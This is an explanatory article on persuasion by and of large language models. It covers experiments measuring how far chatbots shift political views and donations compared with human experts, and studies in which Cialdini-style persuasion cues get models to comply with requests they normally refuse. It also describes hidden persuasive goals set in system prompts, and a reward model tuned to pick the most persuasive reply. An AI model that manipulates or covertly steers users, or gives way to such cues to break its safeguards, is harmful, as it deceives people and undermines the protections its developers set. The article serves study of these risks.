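# Persuasion by and of large language models: how chatbots change people's beliefs, and how persuasion makes models break their own rules

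## What persuasion, manipulation and refusal mean, and how they are measured

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They produce text a word at a time and can converse on almost any subject. A chatbot can change what a person believes or does, and a person can persuade a chatbot to answer a request that it normally declines. Psychologists, political scientists and AI companies have run large experiments on both. Readers can easily misread the results without some idea of how developers make a chatbot and what the reported numbers measure.

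### How a chatbot comes to answer, and to refuse

In pre-training, the first stage, developers feed a model an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust the model until it predicts well what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts. The resulting "base model" can continue text but has not yet learned to respond to users. It may follow a question with another question, as *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) points out, because questions often follow questions in its training text.

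Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it further on sample dialogues in which an assistant gives good answers to a user. People then pick the better of two candidate answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. Developers usually train a separate "reward model" to predict these choices, so that people don't have to read every answer. Some developers also use an AI judge to grade answers against a written set of principles, called a "constitution".

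Models learn to refuse through the same process. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that if raters consistently reward harmless behaviour, training makes safer outputs more probable. Unsafe outputs remain possible. Companies may add a separate filter that blocks certain inputs or outputs, but the model's own refusal is a learned tendency that varies in strength from request to request. Chatbots also choose each word partly at random, so the same chatbot can refuse a request today and answer it tomorrow.

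A model refuses when it declines a request it was trained to treat as off limits, and complies when it answers. A jailbreak is any input that gets the model to answer such a request. Some jailbreaks are technical tricks, such as odd sequences of characters that happen to disrupt a particular model. Others use ordinary conversation. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* quotes the researcher Lennart Meincke as saying that people can get past the protections "with basic persuasion techniques".

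Training on ratings assumes that raters can recognise a good answer. When they reward a pleasing one instead, the model learns sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its answers less accurate.

After training, whoever deploys a model can also give it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user usually does not see. The prompt can specify short answers or a friendly tone, or it can set a goal. In the experiments behind *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the system prompt instructed the model to get each participant to sign a petition without revealing this goal. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little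 effect on political views*, cite the episode to illustrate a common worry that a company could steer the beliefs of millions of users by changing a system prompt or a training procedure.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

In most experiments, persuasion means changing someone's belief, attitude or action through communication. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, to mean doing this by giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness. Deception is manipulation by creating a false belief. Threats count as coercion rather than manipulation, because they leave the target no real choice.

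*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between persuasion, manipulation and deception with the example of a fitness coach. A coach who explains the proven health benefits of exercise is persuading clients in the narrow sense. A coach who shames clients about their bodies is manipulating them, even if everything the coach says is true. Inventing a medical study to close the sale is deception. The same coach can do all three in one conversation, and El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the theoretical distinction "is hard to sustain in practice".

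Ordinary definitions of lying are hard to apply to chatbots because they require the speaker to disbelieve a statement and intend someone else to believe it, and researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs or intentions. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, avoid this problem by defining deception in terms of effects and incentives. A model deceives when it induces a false belief, and deceives strategically when it can produce the true answer but gives the false one where instructions or rewards favour it. A model that simply gets a date wrong meets only the first definition, and they admit that "misleading output" might be a fairer name for that.

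Philosophers have not settled what makes an influence manipulative, even between people. A popular test is whether the influence is hidden. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks whether what must be hidden is the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism, or the way the message was produced. If it is the last, any unlabelled AI-written message would count as manipulation, which seems far too broad. The test may also miss some manipulation. Klenk imagines a digital health assistant that tells a user "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal", a remark with nothing obviously hidden about it. Small favours are also hard to classify. *The Ethics of Manipulation* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists doing someone a small favour so that they feel obliged to agree to a later request among tactics that could reasonably be called manipulative,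 but many people would call it good manners or ordinary salesmanship. The book chapter *An Elusive Concept* (2025) reviews the attempts to define manipulation and suggests that there may be no definition to find.

For chatbots, the most important dispute is whether persuading people with facts can mislead them. A model can overwhelm a listener with true statements that all support one side. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford takes an encouraging view of the finding that models persuade best with evidence and civility. There is a good case for this view, because a listener can check a fact and argue with it. The blog post *Believe Me* argues that true stories can still mislead. Someone can tell an entirely true story about immigration from the point of view of overstretched city services, or an equally true one from the point of view of refugees, and a reader who meets only one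 of these stories is misled.

The disagreement depends on whether leaving facts out counts as misrepresenting them, and on how much a listener can check. In the most persuasive conditions in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the model made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and persuasive conversations across the study lasted nine minutes on average. A listener could in principle check and reject each claim but has little time to do so in practice, so such a conversation falls somewhere between the two definitions. Jones and Bergen use the selective choice of facts as their example of a case with "no bright line".

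Most experiments don't separate persuasion from manipulation and measure only how much people's views changed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, however, counts manipulative cues in the model's messages separately from changes in belief. It calls the second measure "persuasive efficacy" because fair arguments may have caused part of the change. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) instead treats any significant shift of opinion as successful "persuasion and manipulation", and reports success rates between 82% and 99% for models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A convincing lie counts the same as a convincing honest argument, so these rates don't measure how manipulative a model is. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, uses "persuasion" broadly,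 to include deception, capturing attention and building relationships.

### Measuring a change of mind

In the usual experiment on people, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot, and rate the statement again. Researchers randomly assign them either to a chatbot instructed to persuade or to a control group. Hackenburg and colleagues used this design with 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues, and each conversation had two to ten exchanges.

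An invented example with ten people shows the arithmetic. Five people discuss the statement "Drivers should pay to enter the city centre" with a persuasive chatbot. The other five are an active control group, so they also talk to a chatbot, but about recycling.

| Group | Ratings before | Mean before | Ratings after | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive chatbot | 5, 30, 45, 50, 70 | 40 | 15, 50, 55, 70, 70 | 52 |
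| Active control | 10, 35, 40, 40, 75 | 40 | 7, 37, 42, 47, 77 | 42 |

The effect is the difference between the two final means, 52 − 42 = 10 percentage points (pp). The persuaded group's 12-point rise overstates it, because the control group also rose by 2 without hearing anything about road charges, perhaps because rating something twice makes people think about it. The average also hides differences between people: one person in the persuaded group did not move at all, and two moved by 20. Simon compares a shift of about ten points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and walking out lukewarm about it.

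To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. The control group's final ratings have an SD of 25, so the effect is 10 ÷ 25 = 0.4 SD. If people had agreed more closely, with an SD of 12.5, the same ten points would have been 0.8 SD. A real study needs hundreds of people in each group, because in a group of five a single unusual rating can greatly change the average.

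The choice of unit can make the same result look small or large. Velez and colleagues had some participants hold a single, openly persuasive conversation about a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Attitudes moved by 0.36 SD, which was 0.49 of a point on the study's five-point scale, or about 12% of the scale's length. The researchers then took one question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, and counted supporters as "yes" votes and everyone neutral or opposed as "no". Measured this way, the effect was 21 percentage points, because a person who moves from neutral to mild support counts as a whole vote. "Percentage points" can therefore mean points on a rating scale or a share of people, and the two are not interchangeable. A table in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a 40-point rise in people's error rate in the same column as a 9-point shift in agreement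 on policy, with a note that the studies measured their effects differently.

The size of a measured effect depends on what the control group did. With an active control, both groups spend time with a chatbot, so the comparison isolates what the persuasive conversation added. The control group in Akbulut and colleagues' study instead read information cards that favoured one side. Their effects therefore show how much more a chatbot moved people than slanted reading did, and we should expect them to be smaller than effects measured against a chat about another topic, such as recycling. Dropouts can also bias a comparison if one group loses more people than the other. Hackenburg and colleagues lost 2% to 4% of participants after assignment, somewhat unevenly across groups, and got essentially the same results when they assumed that the missing people had not changed their minds.

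The design measures how persuasive a chatbot is once a persuasive conversation is under way, as Velez and colleagues stress. It doesn't measure whether people would choose to have that conversation. Participants in the British study could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they averaged seven, which suggests that they found the conversation interesting. However, they had already signed up for a paid study, and Hackenburg and colleagues themselves say it is unclear to what extent people would keep up such demanding political discussions outside a survey.

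A rating taken straight after the chat doesn't show whether the change lasts, so researchers have to ask again later. Hackenburg and colleagues did so after a month and found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to the model GPT-4o remained. At that rate, the ten-point change in the invented example would shrink to about four points.

### Measuring whether a model gives way

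Experiments on models work the same way, with repeated conversations in place of people. Researchers write two versions of a request that the model tends to refuse. One contains a persuasive cue, typically drawn from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion, and the other has the same length and tone but no cue. To test authority, for example, one version says that a famous AI developer vouched for the request, and the other names someone who knows nothing about AI. Because the model's answers vary, researchers send each version hundreds of times, each in a new conversation, and count how often the model complies.

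Suppose the plain version gets an answer in 300 of 1,000 runs and the version with the cue in 450 of 1,000. The compliance rates are 30% and 45%, so the effect is 15 percentage points. A reporter could also describe the same result as a 50% increase in compliance. With 1,000 runs per version, the margin of error on the 15-point difference is about 4 points either way.

In *Call Me A Jerk*, which they later described as preliminary, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) ran each version of a prompt 1,000 times and had another AI model judge whether each answer complied, yes or no. For *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran 126,000 conversations, testing each combination of three models, six regulated drugs, seven principles and two prompt versions 500 times. Newer models often hedge, which a yes or no doesn't capture,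 so the researchers scored each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The AI judge's scores agreed well, though far from perfectly, with those of two human raters (a correlation of about 0.73). The researchers also picked drugs on which the models neither always refused nor always answered, since otherwise a persuasive cue may be unable to change the compliance rate measurably. In the 2025 study, one control prompt already got an answer 99.9% of the time.

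A large number of runs can make a result seem more reliable than it is, because the runs measure how one model responds to one wording, and it may respond quite differently to another. In the control versions of the 2025 study, the request for a mild insult succeeded between 2% and 90% of the time, depending on the harmless text around it. That difference is larger than the effect of most of the persuasive cues. The study also tested the same model repeatedly, whereas an experiment on people uses a new person for every conversation.

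A compliance rate also doesn't measure how often real users try such cues. Nor does compliance mean that the model has changed in any lasting way, since the next conversation starts afresh from the same training. Most importantly, compliance doesn't show that an answer is harmful or correct. The 2025 study asked for the insult "jerk", which would have hurt nobody. The 2026 study gave its top score to answers that contained a substantive method with specific details, so a confident but useless recipe could score as high as one that works.

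## How far one conversation moves opinions, compared with human persuaders

Early comparisons found that language models persuaded people about as well as other people did. For *Measuring model persuasiveness* (April 2024), Anthropic, which makes Claude, asked people to write arguments of about 250 words for claims such as "emotional AI companions should be regulated", and promised a bonus to the most persuasive author. Anthropic's models wrote arguments for the same 56 claims. Other participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument and rated their support again. The human arguments moved readers slightly more than those of the best model, Claude 3 Opus, but the difference could have been due to chance. Each new generation of Claude was more persuasive than the one before.

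The human writers in that study had no particular expertise in persuasion, and readers could not reply. *This House Debates AI* describes a harder test, in which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B debated 20 experienced debaters in 100 written debates of six turns each. Raters judged the model the winner in 51.2% of the debates, and it ranked sixth of the 21 contestants. However, the raters were judging who debated better, and a reader can think an argument is good without being persuaded by it.

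Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, compared the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders in a quiz. Quiz takers answered ten questions with two options each and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a partner, either a person or the model, who argued for one of the options. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human partners earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. Quiz takers knew that the partner might be a person or an AI and that the advice might not help.

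Participants chose Claude's answer 67.5% of the time and the human partner's answer 59.9% of the time. Those rates include questions that people would have got right anyway, so accuracy is a better measure of persuasion. People working alone got 70.2% right. Honest advice from Claude raised that by 12.2 percentage points, compared with 7.8 for honest human advice. Misleading advice from Claude lowered it by 15.1 points, about twice as much as misleading human advice did.

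Claude's lead over human partners began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each quiz question, mostly because people grew more resistant when Claude argued for wrong answers. After confidently rejecting a wrong answer from Claude, quiz takers followed its later advice less often (60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%). This drop did not occur with human partners. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was more persuasive than people only when arguing for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues compared it with the human partners from the first experiment, not with a new group.

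*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled this contest with six other studies that compared models directly with people, for a total of 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 SD in the models' favour, with a margin of error that runs from a slight human lead to a slight AI lead. Models and people were therefore roughly equal on average, but the individual results varied far more than chance would explain. Seven of the twelve comparisons tested a single written message instead of a conversation, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old when the search for studies ended in May 2025.

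After Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for the model and the topic, live conversation was more persuasive than single messages by about half a standard deviation. This is weak evidence, because the analysis fitted five adjustments to twelve results and also implied that GPT-3 was more persuasive than its successor, GPT-4, which seems unlikely. The pooled figure is best read as describing older models that mostly wrote one-off messages.

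### The contest with experts

The biggest direct comparison, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), used newer models, live conversation and much stronger human persuaders. The researchers ran four preregistered experiments, publishing their plans before collecting data. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations, either with one of 295 human persuaders or with an AI. The AI persuaders were leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

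In the first three experiments, participants discussed ten British policy questions, and a typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether their partner was human.

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to experts in persuasion or debate. The experts chose their issues, researched them in advance and competed for £1,000 bonuses.

| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | AI's lead |
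|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Members of Prolific, an online survey panel, not selected for skill | 8.2 pp |
| Selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | World championship debaters, with about five practice conversations each | 4.6 pp |
| Coached elite debaters | Debaters who also trained with a coaching tool | 4.1 pp |
| Professional canvassers | Staff of a UK fundraising firm, paid £140 an hour, with the issues a week ahead | 5.9 pp |

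These gaps are large, given that the AI's average effect was about 14 points in the first two experiments. The canvassers moved people by 6.9 points, a little over half the AI's effect in the pooled comparison, even though the median canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations. Much of their skill, however, presumably lies in speaking rather than typing. The tournament winners, who were amateurs, did about as well as the canvassers.

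Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how much persuaders within each group differed from one another, since an average can hide a few very persuasive individuals. The typical spread was only about 0.7 points, and no individual reached the AI's average. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied less on facts than on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and careful listening, but the AI still outperformed them by 6.0 points.

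### Coaching the people and slowing the machine

Before the first experiment, the debaters had practised with real participants but had received no feedback on how persuasive they were. For the second, the researchers gave debaters a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own record, and see what the AI would have written at key moments in a conversation.

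Coached debaters still finished 4.1 points behind the AI. How much the coaching helped depends on the baseline. It barely narrowed the 4.6-point lead in the table. But if the debaters are compared only with AI conversations from the same experiment, the gap before coaching was 6.0 points, and coaching may have closed about a third of it.

In the other attempt, the researchers made a version of the AI wait as long as a debater would and write messages of similar length. An unrestricted model answered in under a second with messages averaging 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words.

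The delays were easy to impose, but the models followed word limits only loosely. The researchers therefore reset each model's limit every day to bring its average over the whole experiment close to the debaters' average of 51 words. The new limit was (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*), where *E* is the debaters' average, *M* is the model's average so far and *p* is the share of conversations already collected. For example, a model that had averaged 61 words at the halfway point would get a new limit of (51 − 0.5 × 61) / 0.5, or 41 words. If it averaged 41 words from then on, its final average would be 51. The restricted models averaged 55 words and a delay of 92 seconds.

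This reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points, to about the same level as the coached debaters. Its conversations contained about 12 checkable factual claims, down from 37. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. Their sense of being understood fell too, but only about half as much.

The tie is good evidence that the AI's lead came from how much it could write in the time. It doesn't show whether speed or length mattered more, because the researchers restricted both at once. The AI also won the expert contest while using fewer words such as "completely" and "totally" than the people did. This counts against the explanation Liu and colleagues suggested for their quiz, that models win by sounding certain. In the quiz, Claude's more frequent use of such words went with greater compliance.

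Some of the human disadvantage came from the chat software. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A professional campaign worker who answers messages would have prepared paragraphs to paste in, and could probably send much more text per conversation than a debater composing every sentence live. The experiment doesn't show how much that would narrow the gap.

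### Donations, and how long the effect lasted

Participants can change a rating without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and, after the conversation, let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers compared them with Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

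Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is fairly certain, with a margin of error of about 3.4 pence. The headline claim that AI was "more than 3x" as effective is much less certain, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been as low as 1.5 pence or as high as 11.6. The AI persuaded 6 percentage points more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

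Professionals with years of experience of this charity lost by a wide margin, and participants were deciding whether to give away real money. But the sums were fractions of a pound, and they came from a study bonus, which is easier to part with than money already in a bank account. The researchers call the decision low-stakes and say that results may differ for large or recurring donations. Street fundraisers usually want a monthly commitment, which nobody in this experiment had to make.

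In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back, and 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated their attitudes again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's advantage had shrunk to 1.5 points. Participants in the donation experiment received another pound after about four and a half months, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

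The lasting part of the lead after a single conversation is therefore small. That any of it remained suggests people weren't merely telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since they would have had little reason to stand by those answers most of a year later. It is unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

### What "better than experts" covers

The AI beat the experts at changing a stranger's mind in a typed conversation of about 15 minutes. Its lead held in people's first session and in 45 of 49 subgroups, so a few unusually persuadable groups can't explain it. But participants had volunteered and were paid about £12 an hour, so here too the result may not apply to people who would not choose such a conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the laboratory advantage has not carried over to the real world.

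Speech could help human persuaders, since people speak much faster than they type, and rapport may count for more face to face. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this possibility but cite experiments in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text. Existing relationships may matter more. A friend or doctor who sends a text already has the reader's trust, which neither the debaters nor the AI had, and nobody has shown that an AI could persuade people better than someone they already know.

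The "experts" were also a narrower group than the word might suggest. Linch distinguishes the median professional from people at the peak of human ability, such as Bill Clinton discussing politics in person. The championship debaters were elite, but at debating, where the aim is usually to convince judges rather than the opponent. The canvassers were working professionals. No experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians took part.

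### Voters and campaign advertisements

In principle, policy questions leave people more room to change their minds than a choice between two famous candidates. Lin and colleagues tested this on voters before elections in three countries and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. In the American experiment, participants exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The researchers instructed the model to stay respectful and factual and to fit its arguments to the person's stated preferences. The conversations took about six minutes (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*).

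The 2,306 American participants knew that they were talking to an AI and that it would try to persuade them (*Artificial intelligence*, Nature Asia, 2025). On average, support for the favoured candidate rose by two or three points out of 100. Conversations about policy shifted support more than conversations about personality, and opponents of a candidate moved more than existing supporters. In policy conversations, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump (Waldron, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, 2026). About a third of the effect remained after a month.

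The same method produced much bigger shifts among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, where opponents of the candidate the chatbot argued for moved by about ten points. David Rand, a senior author of the study, called this "shockingly large". An experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also found a shift of at least ten points. One likely reason for the smaller effect in the US presidential race is that most voters already had settled views of Trump and Harris, but the study doesn't establish that.

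According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, Rand also said that about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, changed their voting intention. These figures come from survey answers, and the researchers did not observe anyone's vote.

Much of the attention went to a comparison with political advertising. Waldron reports that the 3.9-point shift was roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections. But by the same yardstick, the pro-Trump chatbot's 1.51-point shift would be only about one and a half times the effect of an advertisement. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, criticise the comparison because the advertisements were tested in other experiments, with different participants, in different years.

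In August 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le at Yale compared chatbots with a video advertisement. They assigned some participants to chat with one of four models that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Others watched a 30- to 60-second video of a person arguing for the same policy, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The chatbots raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points, about one and a half times the video's 13.5.

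The experiment was also meant to include a video against raising the minimum wage, but because of a technical fault, those participants saw a blank page. Chen and colleagues instead used a result from their earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. With this adjustment, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points and the video's was 5.9. Without it, the video's effect was 9.7 points, so the size of the chatbots' lead depends heavily on the adjustment.

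Even the direct comparison on immigration is between quite different experiences. The typical chat had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot, while the video lasted no more than a minute. Some of the chatbots' advantage may come simply from holding people's attention for longer. A campaign can also much more easily show a short video to someone who did not ask for it than get that person to chat with a bot.

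A second experiment in November 2025 brought the total to 19,145 participants and tested newer models, which always argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. Claude had also come first in August, and Grok close to last. The order in the middle means little because the estimates overlap, but on the minimum wage the gap between Claude and Grok was much larger than chance would explain.

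The effects also depended on how the researchers instructed the models. They either simply asked the model to persuade or told it to rely on information, which had been the most effective instruction in the 2025 British study of 707 issues. The information instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 points to 20.3 but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. GPT-5 with the plain request was the most persuasive combination in the experiment.

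## What makes a chatbot's arguments persuasive

The 2025 British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science*, is the largest attempt to find out why some chatbots persuade better than others. The researchers tested 19 models in three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. They randomly varied each model's training, its instructions and what it was told about the participant, changing each separately so that they could estimate its effect.

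The study has two sample sizes, 76,977 and 42,357, because many people took part more than once. The larger one adds up everyone who finished each experiment: 29,560 people in the first, 27,605 in the second and 19,812 in the third. The smaller one counts each account on the recruitment platform Prolific once, which gives the number of different people. The study included more than 91,000 persuasive conversations because most participants in the first experiment had two.

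### Model size

Bigger models were more persuasive when everything else was equal. To test this, the researchers gave the same chat training to ten models from two freely available families, Qwen and Llama. The smallest model moved participants by 1.2 points on the 100-point scale, and the largest moved them by 8.7.

The researchers measured size by *C*, the amount of computation used in pre-training, in units of 10²¹ operations. For these ten models, the effect in percentage points was roughly

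0.4 + 1.8 × log₁₀(*C*).

The logarithm goes up by one each time *C* is multiplied by ten, so ten times the computation adds about 1.8 points. For a Llama model with *C* = 720, the logarithm is 2.86 and the predicted effect is about 5.5 points. The measured effect was 5.2 points in the first experiment and 5.9 in the second.

Size no longer reliably predicted persuasiveness among models that companies had trained for chat in their own ways. Grok-3 probably took about twelve times as much computation to train as GPT-4o, but it moved people by 9.1 points, while the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved them by 11.8. The August 2024 version moved them by 8.6. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference between the two versions to post-training because both are thought to be the same size, but this is an inference, since companies don't publish the details of their training. If it is right,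 one update to GPT-4o's post-training added 3.2 points, about as much as the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation.

### Training a chatbot to persuade

The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. One method was to train them on about 9,000 of the first experiment's conversations, chosen because people had changed their minds more than their starting views and backgrounds predicted. This added only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance.

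A reward model worked much better. Instead of human raters' preferences, this one predicted how far a conversation would move the participant. The researchers built and used it as follows:

1. They collected 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, along with participants' ratings before and after.
2. They cut each conversation into partial versions, containing the first turn, the first two turns, and so on.
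3. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to read a partial conversation and predict how persuasive the whole conversation would turn out to be. It also learned to predict the participant's next message and their opinion of the conversation, which helped to stop it from memorising its examples.
4. In the later experiments, each time a participant sent a message, the chatbot wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies.
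5. The reward model scored every candidate, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

Suppose a participant objects that a road charge would hurt low-paid workers. One candidate reply expresses sympathy, and the reward model predicts that it would lead to a final shift of 3 points. Another describes a discount for low earners and has a predicted shift of 6 points. The participant sees the second reply, and the process repeats with their next message.

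This selection increased the persuasive effect of two Llama models by an average of 2.3 points. The often-quoted figure of 51% comes from the smaller model, whose effect rose from 5.9 to 9.0 points. The larger model's effect rose by 28%, from 7.6 to 9.8 points. For the commercial models, the average gain was only 0.6 points.

The gain was probably smaller because the commercial models' candidate replies were too similar. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 candidates will be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 20 about 1.9. Writing more candidates therefore helps only a little, while halving the differences between their scores halves the gain.

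With the reward model's help, the small Llama model was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* quotes Hackenburg as saying that "very small, widely-available models can be fine-tuned" to match huge commercial ones. But the reward model, which chose between the small model's replies, was a specially trained GPT-4o. When the researchers trained the small model itself on successful conversations, it reached only 6.7 points. The study did not test whether a small reward model works as well, so someone with a laptop and no access to a large model might not get the same result.

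### Instructions

Changing a chatbot's instructions is much easier than training it. The researchers compared a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible with seven more specific strategies. The table shows the results of the third experiment, which used only commercial models.

| Strategy | What the chatbot was told to do | Effect compared with basic instruction | Checkable claims per conversation |
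|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and pieces of evidence | +2.8 pp | 21.8 |
| Mixed | Choose freely among all the strategies | +1.9 pp | 12.4 |
| Debate | Use techniques from parliamentary debates | +1.2 pp | 12.8 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a story | −0.8 pp | 6.9 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | −0.9 pp | 12.0 |
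| Moral reframing | Appeal to the listener's moral values | −1.8 pp | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views before arguing | −3.5 pp | 2.4 |

Across all three experiments, the information strategy had an average effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic instruction's 8.3. This is surprising to people who think political opinions depend mainly on identity and emotion. Campaigners developed deep canvassing, for example, because they believed listening works better than reciting facts.

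Listening and storytelling may still be persuasive when people do them, since a chatbot has no personal experiences to share and its listeners may doubt its sympathy. The information strategy made GPT-5 much less persuasive in the later American experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, so it isn't the best strategy for every chatbot.

### Conversation, and what remained a month later

Some participants read a persuasive message of about 200 words instead of having a conversation. Messages from GPT-4o moved them by 6.1 points, and messages from GPT-4.5 by 6.9. Conversations with the same models moved participants about 50% more, a difference of 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4.5.

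However, much of this advantage had disappeared when the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again a month later. The effect of a conversation with GPT-4o had dropped from 8.8 points to 3.2, and the effect of reading its message from 6.1 to 3.0. The margin of error is wide enough that conversation may still have had a modest lead, but a short text may have nearly as much lasting effect as a nine-minute conversation.

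The effect of the participants' second conversations, which covered a much wider range of issues, lasted slightly better, with 3.8 of the original 9.0 points remaining. The researchers did not follow up with participants in the later experiments, so nobody knows whether the extra persuasion from the reward model lasts.

### Information density

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most persuasive chatbots made many checkable factual claims per conversation, and they argue that this information density alone explains much of the difference in persuasiveness between chatbots. They measured it with GPT-4o, which picked out 466,769 such claims in the chatbots' messages. Its counts agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages.

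Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers also estimated the average number of claims for every combination of model, training, instructions and personalisation. This number accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasiveness between combinations, and for 75% among commercial models. These percentages describe differences between chatbots, not why some people changed their minds and others didn't.

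Participants' own impressions fit this account. After the conversation, they rated their agreement with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot", and agreement was highest for the most persuasive strategies.

The number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness, though. The norms strategy produced about as many claims as the debate strategy, but it was less persuasive than the basic instruction. Perhaps being told that other people agree is not a good reason to change one's mind, however many statistics come with it. Grok-3 is another exception, as the next table shows. In each cell, the first number is for all other instructions and the second is for the information strategy.

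| Model | Claims per conversation | Persuasive effect | Claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 → 10.9 | 8.5 → 10.4 pp | 90% → 84% |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 10.5 → 15.5 pp | 82% → 72% |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 → 27.8 | 11.8 → 15.4 pp | 78% → 62% |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 9.0 → 11.8 pp | 73% → 45% |

All four models made more claims and became more persuasive when told to use information. Grok-3 made the most claims but was less persuasive than GPT-4.5 or the newer version of GPT-4o.

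The reward model's success is also hard to explain by the number of claims. It added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models, which at 0.3 points per claim would account for about 0.35 points of the 2.3-point gain. The reward model must also have been selecting replies for something else, such as claims that better answered the listener's objection.

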